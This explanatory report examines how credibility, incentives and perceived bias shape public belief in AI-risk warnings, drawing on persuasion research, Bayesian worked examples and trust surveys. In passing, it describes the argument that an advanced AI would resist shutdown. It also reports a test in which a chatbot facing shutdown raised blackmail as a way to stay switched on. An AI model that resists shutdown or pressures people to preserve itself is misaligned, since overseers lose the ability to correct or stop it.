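# Public trust in people who warn about AI risk: how credibility and perceived bias affect belief

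## Who warns the public about AI, and what makes a source credible

Since 2023, scientists, company leaders, campaigners and makers of online videos have warned the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction. Other people with comparable credentials call the warnings nonsense. Few listeners can check the technical claims themselves, so what they believe depends a good deal on whether they think the speaker knows the subject and whether they think money or allegiance decides what the speaker says. Psychologists and communication researchers study these judgements as source credibility, mostly using messages about medicine, climate or consumer products. Studies that use messages about AI are recent and few.

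### Existential risk and present harms

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The usual argument is that a system more capable than people at most intellectual work would pursue whatever goals its training had produced, and developers have no reliable way to make those goals match what people want. Shutdown would interfere with almost any goal, so the system would have a reason to resist it. AI safety researchers call it "instrumental convergence" when agents with quite different aims pursue the same intermediate ends, such as staying in operation. Some sceptics expect AI to remain a tool with no drives of its own, and others think people could always turn a misbehaving system off.

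The present harms of AI include discrimination by hiring or policing software, job loss, deepfakes, and the traumatic, badly paid contract work behind chatbots. People can worry about both these harms and extinction, but present harms are easier to verify. A reporter can document a discriminatory hiring tool, and workers know when they have lost their jobs without an expert telling them. Extinction by AI has no precedent, so the case for that risk rests on argument and on laboratory tests that outsiders find hard to judge. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) describes how people who cannot assess what is true ask whom to believe instead.

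### From the 2023 statement to online creators

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta had not signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

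The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* contains no argument. According to its web page, the statement is meant to make severe risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. Its evidence was the list of signatories, and critics focused on who had signed. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, and said it drew attention away from exploited labour and stolen data. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the companies were bluffing, though he accepted that most signatories meant well. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that governments should address present and future dangers together.

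Wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, reports that some groups had turned to the general public and begun to train and pay creators, people who make videos, podcasts or posts for an online audience. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, said the change came because the field now had plenty of research on how AI can evade human control but too few people who could explain it.

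### The speakers and their incentives

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes the people who speak publicly about AI risk as a range of competing voices. Different kinds of speakers stand to gain different things, which supports this description over the division into "doomers" and "boosters" that press coverage often uses.

Company leaders have the most obvious financial stake in AI, but it gives them reasons both to warn and to reassure. A warning advertises the power of their product and may bring rules that suit large firms. In *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who signed the 2023 statement, and Nathan Sanders argued that the regulation Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were then asking for would be expensive to comply with and so hold back start-ups.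 But a warning also invites restrictions on the leader's own business, and reassurance may fend them off. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls that nonsense, though both men's companies make their money from AI. Knowing that a speaker profits from AI is therefore not enough to predict what he will say about it.

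Academic scientists usually depend less on sales, but they compete for grants, and both industry and donors worried about extinction fund research. Warning the public has also been socially risky. Hendrycks said in 2023 that many people in the field would voice such fears only in private. That risk presumably fell once hundreds of colleagues had signed a public warning, and public attention became a possible reward.

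Many listeners give more credence to former employees of AI companies because they gave up a salary, the goodwill of colleagues, and perhaps shares. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that his former colleagues' fear of AI was "not a marketing stunt". His post drew 24.1 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Leaving can also bring rewards, such as an audience and sometimes a second career in research or advocacy.

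Campaign groups depend on donations from people who already think the danger is real, so a group that decided the risk was small would lose its income and its purpose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, also sees a bias in the other direction. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in the AI safety movement risk being too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them. The campaign groups' opponents include super PACs (US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump. These committees accuse the campaigners of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Civil rights groups also have a reason to resent talk of extinction, because it competes with their issues for policymakers' time.

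Journalists need readers, and both alarming stories and debunkings can attract them. Some of their employers also do business with AI firms. The Washington Post, for example, has a content partnership with OpenAI. Science educators on video platforms, such as the hosts of Veritasium, which has more than 20 million subscribers, cover many subjects, and a claim that turns out wrong or looks paid for could damage their reputation in all of them.

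Creators who specialise in AI depend more directly on what the audience clicks. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species covers AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised blackmail as a way to stay switched on. The video did poorly. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and by his account the video went on to reach 10 million views. Results like this give creators an incentive to alarm viewers. Creators who give tips on using AI have little to gain from doing so, because their audience would like the technology to be useful.

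### What credibility means

Source credibility is how believable an audience finds a speaker. Researchers usually divide it into expertise (whether the audience thinks the speaker knows the subject) and trustworthiness (whether it thinks the speaker is sincere and means well). *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* ties trustworthiness to the speaker's motives, with commercial gain as the standard example of a motive that undermines it. Hendriks and colleagues divide trustworthiness further into integrity (honesty, objectivity and keeping to scientific standards) and benevolence (goodwill towards others).

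Perceived objectivity is narrower. It is the audience's judgement that money, ideology or allegiance does not decide what the speaker says. It does not fit neatly into the older scheme. Hendriks and colleagues had 237 volunteers rate a fictitious science blogger on 18 pairs of adjectives, and dropped the pair "impartial–partial" because it did not fit any of the three groups formed by the other ratings. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one adjective pair and one invented blogger. But Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *Consuming Information from Sources Perceived as Biased versus Untrustworthy*, also report that consumers treat bias and untrustworthiness as different things, so an audience can see a campaigner as entirely sincere but still one-sided.

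A source's credibility has a moderate effect on persuasion. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, which pooled experiments that measured attitudes directly after a message. Audiences of more credible sources changed their attitudes by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations more than audiences of less credible ones. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 65 per cent of the people who heard the more credible source would be more persuaded than the average person who heard the less credible one. The size of the effect depended on how much people already knew, how firmly they held their views and how soon the researchers asked.

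Arguments about these speakers tend to confuse three questions: whether the speaker is unbiased, whether the audience thinks so, and whether the claim is true. The first depends on the speaker's motives and loyalties, and the third depends on AI. Credibility research measures the second. The answer to one question doesn't determine the others. An executive might exaggerate a danger to impress investors and still turn out to be right, a professor with nothing to gain may be honestly mistaken, and viewers may trust a likeable host without knowing who paid for the episode. Baker's charge of hype and Coxon's denial of a marketing stunt are both about motive, and neither settles how dangerous AI is. Motive does bear on truth indirectly, because a claim that the speaker would have made whatever the facts should change a listener's beliefs very little.

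### Why deferring to experts is hard

Experts disagree widely about existential risk from AI, so a layperson can't simply adopt the majority view, as they can on many scientific subjects. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement, but Yann LeCun, the third of the so-called godfathers of AI, did not (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Published estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, known as "P(doom)", range from effectively zero, from LeCun, to 99 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025).

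Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these figures total 120 per cent, at least about a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, but a headline writer could use the same survey to report that "most experts worry" or that "many experts see exaggeration". Field describes two clusters of belief, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and another that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers gave the statement that the risks are overstated an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff.

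That comparison included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed took part. They answered before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026, and Field warns that rapid progress can make survey results out of date within a few years.

It is also unclear who counts as an expert. Only 21 per cent of Field's respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard the name. Those who knew it were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the research explains some of the scepticism, but the correlation is weak (−0.23, or about 5 per cent of the variation), and the causation could as easily run the other way, with worried people seeking out the literature. The safety researchers knew slightly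 less about some standard machine-learning methods, so each side has some grounds for calling the other unqualified.

People also disagree about whether experience inside an AI company makes a source more credible. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. But outsiders see less of what the newest systems can do, so discounting everyone in the industry would also mean discounting much of the first-hand knowledge.

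Even agreement among experts is hard to weigh, because it counts for more when they reached their views separately. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano knows the subject as well as almost anyone, but he wrote an influential paper with Amodei in 2016, so his support for a warning from inside Amodei's company is not quite independent. *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, an October 2026 commentary in Talking Points Memo, describes a search for a detached authority that led to a report from the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US government. The commentator thought the report's recommendations sensible, but then found that its footnotes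 led overwhelmingly to the same few writers whose judgement he already distrusted.

### What each kind of study can show

In a survey, researchers ask many people the same questions at one time. The results can show how common a belief is and which beliefs go together, if the people who answer resemble those who don't, but they can't show what caused the beliefs.

Randomised experiments can show what causes a change in belief. Researchers randomly assign people to see different versions of something, so any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the versions. In a messenger experiment, the text stays the same and only the named speaker changes. Field's survey included a small randomised experiment that varied more than the speaker. Each participant read one of four passages: a summary of the risks by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay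 on dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario, or, as a baseline, a magazine article about AI that left out extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was small enough to be chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, a little over twenty per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The passages also differed in author, argument and tone, so even a clear result would not have shown which of these caused it.

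A before-and-after study measures the same people's views before and after a talk, article or video. It shows whether their answers changed, but without a comparison group it cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of other news in the meantime, or from a demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers or hosts want to hear. Field also took ratings before and after the reading, and he used the people who got the magazine article as a comparison group. He did not follow up with participants later, so his study cannot show whether any changes in their views lasted.

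A case report describes a single event in detail, as with Spartz's retitled video. It can show that something happened, and often suggests how. It can't show how often the same tactic fails, because creators have more reason to talk about their hits than about titles that changed nothing. Spartz's figure is also a count of views, which doesn't measure whether viewers believed the video.

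## Theories of how people judge a speaker's knowledge and motives

Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists have tested why the same words persuade more from one speaker than from another. Their theories describe how audiences respond to speakers, which differs from how audiences should respond according to probability theory in ways that matter for warnings about AI.

### Credible sources and their fading advantage

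Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale the same articles attributed to different sources. Each booklet held four articles on topics of the day, such as whether a practical atomic submarine could yet be built. Some booklets attributed the submarine article to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others to Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In an earlier questionnaire, 94 per cent of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1 per cent had called Pravda trustworthy. The students gave their opinions on the topics five days before reading the articles, right after reading them and four weeks later.

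The articles shifted opinion in a net 23 per cent of cases when they carried a trusted name (shifts towards the article's conclusion minus shifts away from it), compared with just under 7 per cent when they carried a distrusted one. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, with 84 and 82 per cent of quiz answers correct, so the gap came from how far they believed the source rather than how much they learned.

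Four weeks later the advantage had gone. The net change had fallen to about 12 per cent for trusted sources and risen to about 14 per cent for distrusted ones. Hovland and two earlier collaborators had already named this kind of delayed rise the "sleeper effect". Hovland and Weiss suggest that people gradually stop connecting what they read with who wrote it. In their account, readers also forget some of the content, which reduces the influence of trusted sources, but with a distrusted source this loss is outweighed as suspicion fades. Readers need not forget the source's name for this to happen, since more than half the students could still give it when asked.

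The main results come from 61 students who attended all three sessions. Every article was attributed to a named source, so the experiment can't show whether Oppenheimer's name raised belief or Pravda's lowered it. Hovland and Weiss deliberately chose sources who might plausibly have taken either side. They expected no sleeper effect when a speaker and a cause are so closely tied that people always think of them together. If that is right, suspicion should last longer against a campaigner known only for warning about AI than against a general-interest channel that once ran a sponsored episode on it.

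The students' own opinions affected their judgement of the articles at least as much as the named sources did. When the source was trusted, 72 per cent of students who already agreed with the conclusion thought the facts justified it, compared with 50 per cent of the others. When the source was distrusted, the figures were 51 and 37 per cent. So when people call a speaker biased, it may be partly because they disagree with the speaker.

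Credible speakers' immediate advantage in persuasion held up in later experiments, but *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of evidence, also finds that credibility makes a speaker less persuasive under some conditions.

### Statements against interest

A low-status speaker can gain credibility by making a statement against interest, which is a claim that loses the speaker money, standing or allies. Listeners tend to assume that the speaker would accept the loss only if the claim were true. The standard reference is a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, in which a criminal argued for stronger law enforcement and proved very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*. A criminal has little authority on justice, but he was arguing against his obvious interest in weaker policing.

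*Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) found a limit to this. In the study, 66 students judged the opening of an essay about who should receive a university scholarship. The writer, a fictitious Black student named Bill Johnston, was a finalist for it. In two versions, he argued either for himself or for a rival finalist. In the other two, a whole group would get the scholarships, and he argued either for minority students or for the children of alumni, a group he did not belong to. None of the participants belonged to either group, so none had a stake in the outcome.

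Johnston seemed more trustworthy when he gave up his own chance. Arguing against his group surprised readers but did not make them trust him more. Petty and colleagues suggest that readers saw him in the group case as both rising above self-interest and being disloyal. In a second experiment, the surprise made people examine the message more closely. The group result comes from a single pairing of groups, and reactions to a Black student who argues for alumni's children may have more to do with race than with loyalty in general.

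The difference matters for AI because people use "against interest" loosely. An employee who resigns and gives up a salary acts against their own interest. A tenured computer scientist who calls the field dangerous mostly puts colleagues' interests at risk. By analogy with Johnston, some listeners will admire the scientist's candour and others will see a defector. The scientist might still benefit from the surprise if the arguments are good.

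### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

Speakers can mislead people without lying to them. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken built a theory around this idea in 1978, and *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their experiment. Participants read about a small town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal, at some financial risk, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech supporting the environmental side.

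Some participants learned that the lawyer had past ties to either industry or environmental groups. If he had environmental ties, they thought him sincere but suspected that his background had distorted his view of the facts. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken called this a knowledge bias. Other participants learned who was in the audience. If the lawyer was speaking to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism, participants suspected him of saying what the audience wanted to hear, which is a reporting bias. Either suspicion made him less persuasive than when his past or his audience gave him reason to take the opposite position.

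Two rules from the psychologist Harold Kelley underlie both results. In discounting, listeners are less likely to attribute a message to the facts when the speaker's situation already explains it. In augmentation, they infer that the facts must have been strong because the speaker's situation should have produced the opposite message.

The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Persuasive Strategies Related to the Source* quotes the communication scholar O'Keefe, who pairs reporting bias with low trustworthiness and knowledge bias with low expertise. The second pairing is too simple for the AI debate. The lawyer's suspected bias came from the company he had kept, and nobody had told readers that he was ignorant. A safety researcher can know the technical literature thoroughly and still weigh it one-sidedly after years among colleagues who share the same fear. The same could be true of an engineer who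 has spent a career among optimists. Bias also differs from untrustworthiness, and Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) argue in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* that it has its own effect on persuasion.

The two biases also call for different remedies. A chief executive with shares in an AI company invites suspicion of a reporting bias, which selling the shares would help to reduce. A campaigner who has believed in the danger since university invites suspicion of a knowledge bias, which no financial sacrifice would reduce. Resigning from a well-paid job is good evidence that someone is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

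Predictable speakers may lose less than this theory implies. Wood notes that some experiments did not find the predicted effects. In one, from 1968, a speaker who said what his position led people to expect lost a little credibility but persuaded as well as a speaker about whom the audience had no expectations. That would mean surprising speakers gain more than predictable ones lose. Wood also draws on social judgment theory, according to which a message very far from the listener's own view changes that view little or not at all. So if a listener finds human extinction by AI absurd, even a warning that harms the speaker's own interests may only raise doubts about the speaker's judgement.

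### When people weigh the arguments themselves

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model is a theory of when people's attitudes depend on the speaker or the arguments. "Elaboration" means careful thought about the arguments. People with both the motivation and the ability to think carefully take the central route, and their attitudes depend on the quality of the arguments. Others take the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert. Alarming content can persuade people through either route, and it is also studied separately in research on fear appeal theory.

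Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the idea on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students listened to a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. The experimenters varied three things. The rule would start either the next year, when it would affect the listeners, or in ten years, when it wouldn't. The report behind the recording came either from a class at a local high school or from a national commission under a Princeton professor. The arguments were either strong, with statistics from universities that had brought in such exams, or weak, such as the story of a friend of the author's who had taken one and now had a prestigious job.

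If the exam was ten years off, the students relied on the source, and the commission won significantly more agreement than the high-school class. If it was coming the next year, the source made no significant difference, and the quality of the arguments mattered more than it did for the distant exam. As a check, the students also rated how qualified the author was on an 11-point scale. The quality of the arguments affected these ratings more than the author's credentials did. The commission scored 6.8 and the school class 5.7, while authors with strong arguments scored 7.6 and authors with weak ones 4.9, regardless of who they were said to be.

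A listener who places AI danger decades away is in roughly the position of the students in the ten-year group, and would probably rely on the speaker's credibility. Someone who expects the danger soon has more reason to examine the arguments, but may not be able to judge them well. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) point out that a highly motivated person who lacks the ability to scrutinise a message may have to fall back on cues such as the speaker's credibility. Students can judge whether an exam sounds useful, but few people can judge whether a laboratory test of a chatbot resembles how the system would behave in ordinary use, so worry about AI may lead them to look for a trustworthy speaker instead of a better argument.

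People who seem to be weighing a speaker's arguments may be responding to how many there are. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), students read a message with either two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable person. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, whether or not the person was likeable. Likeability mattered more to students who expected to discuss a different topic. This fits the Missouri result, but Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman objected that a reader can count six arguments without thinking about any of them. An hour-long video with dozens of examples could persuade viewers in the same way, through its length and the number of examples.

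Trust can also make an audience less careful. Petty and colleagues, in the paper with the scholarship essays, cite a 1995 experiment by Joseph Priester and Petty in which people examined a message less closely when its author had argued against self-interest. The effect appeared mostly among people who don't much enjoy thinking for its own sake. Listeners may therefore miss a weakness in a whistleblower's argument that they would have noticed in an executive's. An executive with a strong argument can benefit from distrust, because it leads the audience to examine the argument more closely.

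Petty and Cacioppo predict that attitudes people form by weighing arguments will last longer, resist counter-argument better and guide behaviour more than attitudes based on a cue. On this account, a viewer who worries about AI because a favourite presenter does will probably stop worrying sooner than one who followed the reasoning.

### Noticing a persuasion attempt

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright added the listener's own knowledge of persuasion in a theoretical 1994 article in the Journal of Consumer Research. In their persuasion knowledge model, people learn over a lifetime how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them. When a listener recognises an action as a tactic, its meaning changes. For example, a listener might take a podcast host's remark that he sleeps better on a certain mattress as a friendly tip. Once she realises that it is an advertisement, she also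 considers the host's motives.

Friestad and Wright allowed that listeners who notice a persuasion tactic may still go along with it, because they decide that the tactic is fair or that the speaker is open about it. But noticing the tactic can also make a message fail when it would otherwise have worked, even if every statement in it is true. Researchers have since tested this largely with sponsorship disclosures.

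Hovland had seen something similar in the 1940s, when he and his collaborators studied US Army orientation films. Soldiers who took a film for propaganda changed their opinions less than soldiers who thought its purpose was to inform. But Hovland and Weiss recognized that the soldiers who suspected propaganda may have been suspicious people whom no film would have persuaded. That was a reason for them to control which source each participant saw named in their own experiment.

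The model helps explain why creators worry about how they reveal funding. A viewer who learns from the comments that an AI safety group paid for a video may reinterpret all of it, including the parts the creator would have made anyway. Whether that reaction is reasonable depends on how much the payment should count as evidence.

### How far a warning should move a rational listener

Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

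posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express what the listener believed before hearing the warning. A probability of 10 per cent, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely this particular speaker is to issue the warning if the danger is real than if it is not. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any actual speaker.

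Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, then hears a sincere expert warn about it. Experts make mistakes, so this one would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the listener's odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31 per cent.

Now suppose the listener learns that the expert was paid and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the payment made the expert warn regardless of the facts. If the danger is real, the probability of a warning becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it isn't, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The ratio of the two drops to 1.5, and the listener's belief in the danger rises only to about 14 per cent.

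A third speaker has something to lose by warning, so she rarely does it. She would warn with probability 0.4 if the danger were real and 0.02 if it were not. Her warning is therefore 20 times as likely if the danger is real, and hearing it raises the listener's belief in the danger to about 69 per cent. The table also includes a speaker who would warn whether or not the danger were real, and a listener whose initial belief is 1 per cent.

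| Speaker | Chance of warning if danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after warning, from 10% | Belief after warning, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% | 4% |
| Expert with a 50% chance of warning because of payment | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 1.5% |
| Speaker for whom warning is costly | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 69% | 17% |
| Speaker certain to warn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 1% |

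The costly warning is powerful because the speaker is assumed to have only a 0.02 chance of warning when there is no danger, and that figure may be too low. Cost makes a warning more credible only if it deters false alarms more than true ones. If it halved both of the sincere expert's probabilities, to 0.4 and 0.1, the ratio would still be 4. Cost filters out people who don't mean what they say (reporting bias). It does much less to filter out people who are sincerely wrong (knowledge bias), because they feel the same duty to speak as people who are right. If a speaker's whole circle shares a mistaken fear, her chance of warning when there is no danger might be 0.2 instead of 0.02, and then her resignation should move the listener only from 10 per cent to 18.

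A speaker's silence should also change what listeners believe. If the sincere expert says nothing, belief should fall from 10 per cent to under 3. If the speaker with a lot to lose says nothing, it should fall only to about 6, because she would probably have kept quiet either way. The fact that most employees of AI companies have not resigned in protest is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

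The calculation also shows how two reasonable people can hear the same warning and disagree about the speaker. Suppose both think there is an even chance that payment has decided what the expert will say. After the warning, a listener who had put the chance of the danger at 10 per cent should think it 79 per cent likely that payment decided the expert's message. A listener who had started at 50 per cent should think it 67 per cent likely. The less likely the warning seemed beforehand, the more likely it is that payment explains it. Hovland and Weiss's students thought less of an article when they disagreed with it, and some of that pattern could therefore be sound inference. Their opinions four weeks later could not be, because a rational listener who remembers a claim but forgets its source should still remember how much to discount it.

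### The argument "they are paid, so ignore them"

The genetic fallacy is the error of rejecting a claim as false because of its source. As the table shows, payment can lower a warning's likelihood ratio towards 1, where the warning provides no evidence and belief stays at 10 per cent, but payment can't by itself lower belief any further. If a speaker would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, it is reasonable to ignore the testimony, but the payment still doesn't show that the danger is invented.

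Most payments are not so decisive, and a listener who knows which way a speaker leans can correct for it. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) studied how people do this by asking participants to estimate the value of used cars after hearing from sources who had examined them. The sources differed in mechanical skill and in whether they were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. A sensible buyer lowers a good mechanic's estimate if he is the seller's friend, but still uses it. The correction is harder with AI because there is no book value to compare the estimate with, and nobody knows how much a given sum of money inflates a person's fears.

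Discounting also applies only to the part of a message that listeners have to take on trust. If a sponsored video contains an argument that listeners can follow, or describes a test whose published report they can read, the sponsorship doesn't affect whether the argument is valid or the description accurate. But listeners can't check what the video left out. A paid speaker can mislead by choosing only the true statements that help, as barristers do. The best protection is to hear someone who is paid, or inclined, to argue the other side. Weak arguments from a motivated speaker can even count against the claim. If a well-funded campaign has had years to find its best evidence and that evidence is weak, a listener has some reason to think that nothing better exists.

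In practice, people can often check only the first step or two of an argument about AI. Someone who checks a video's claim about a chatbot test against the company's report still relies on the company to have run the test properly and described it fairly. At that point the argument depends on testimony, and the speaker's incentives matter again.

The argument also assumes that the money changed what the speaker said, when often it may only have changed how many people heard it. An organisation that wants to spread a warning has little reason to pay a sceptic to recite it when it can look for creators who already agree and pay for more videos, better production or advertising. Those creators may say just what they would have said without the money, in which case their opinions were not bought.

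Even so, the funder's choice of creator affects how much a viewer should learn from that creator's worry. Suppose a funder looks through twenty creators, each of whom would independently come to a view with the sincere expert's probabilities, and sponsors one who has decided to warn. The funder is almost certain to find one if the danger is real, and still has about a 99 per cent chance if it isn't. A viewer who sees the video only because of the sponsorship should therefore raise their estimate that the danger is real from 10 per cent to barely more than 10, even though the creator is honest and nobody touched the script. The full ratio of 4 applies to a viewer who had already followed the creator for years because of videos about something else, since the funder didn't choose the creator for that viewer. For everyone else, the most useful figure would be how many of the twenty creators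 shared the worry before any money was on offer, but audiences hardly ever see it.

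## Surveys of trust in AI scientists, AI companies and online creators

How much suspected bias weakens a warning about AI depends partly on how suspicious people already are. Survey researchers have asked Americans how much they trust AI scientists, company leaders, government and other sources on AI. Respondents report low trust in company leaders and higher trust in independent experts. But the same polls give reasons to doubt that the public ignores warnings from inside the industry.

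### How AI scientists compare with other scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares how Americans see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Its data come from a national probability panel, a standing group of adults whom a survey firm selects at random to represent the population. Panel members answered questions about climate scientists in November 2023 (1,538 people), and about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716).

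Participants rated 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), which the researchers grouped into five factors:

- **Credibility:** whether scientists are competent and trustworthy and share the respondent's values.
- **Prudence:** whether they cut corners, think themselves superior or cause unintended consequences.
- **Unbiasedness:** whether they reach unbiased conclusions in their own field and can overcome human and political biases.
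- **Self-correction:** whether they catch mistakes, take responsibility for them and prevent fraud.
- **Benefit:** whether their findings help the respondent and the country.

The table gives average scores for eight of the statements. A higher score is always more favourable, so a low score for unintended consequences means people think the scientists cause a lot of them.

| Statement | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Difference | Climate scientists, 2023 |
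|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 | 3.62 |
| Findings benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 | 3.29 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 | 2.99 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 | 3.31 |
| Biased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 0.45 | 3.31 |
| Able to overcome bias | 2.77 | 3.19 | 0.42 | 3.08 |
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 | 3.83 |
| Prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 | 3.19 |

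AI scientists trail scientists in general by much more on trustworthiness than on competence, so people seem to doubt their intentions more than their knowledge. Walter and colleagues attribute the overall gap to unintended consequences, which got the lowest score of all 13 statements. But the gap was slightly wider on trustworthiness and personal benefit than on unintended consequences.

A trust score of 2.97 is almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, which suggests ambivalence more than hostility. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which runs the panel, reported that in 2024 only 28 per cent of respondents agreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, compared with 59 per cent for scientists in general. Fifteen per cent agreed that AI scientists share their values and 35 per cent disagreed, so about half took neither side. Similarly, 23 per cent agreed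 that AI scientists reach unbiased conclusions in their field and 38 per cent disagreed.

Walter and colleagues also tested which of the five factors were associated with support for federal funding of AI research. In 2025, people who rated AI scientists higher on credibility, prudence or benefit were more likely to support funding. After controlling for those ratings, perceived unbiasedness had no detectable association with support, and the same was true for climate science and science in general. Perceived unbiasedness may therefore matter less on its own than people assume when they argue publicly about motives. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who think scientists are unbiased also tend to find them credible, which makes the two hard to separate, and because supporting research funding is different from believing a warning.

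### Who counts as an AI scientist

The Annenberg questionnaire referred to "scientists studying AI". A respondent could have pictured a university professor, an engineer at OpenAI or Geoffrey Hinton, but many probably thought first of the people who build AI. In 2024, 59 per cent of respondents agreed that AI science "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones", and 9 per cent disagreed. Agreeing lowers the AI scientists' score, but anyone who agrees already accepts a mild version of the warning about AI risk, so some of the apparent distrust of AI scientists is belief that AI is dangerous.

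Distrust of AI developers could make warnings about AI more believable, so these scores don't show that the public will dismiss scientists who give them. If people already suspect developers of recklessness, a campaigner who accuses them of it will sound plausible, and a developer who admits the danger is speaking against their own interest. Distrust would make warnings less believable if people thought that AI researchers exaggerate everything about their work, including the dangers. Walter and colleagues did not ask about warnings, so their data don't show which reaction is more common.

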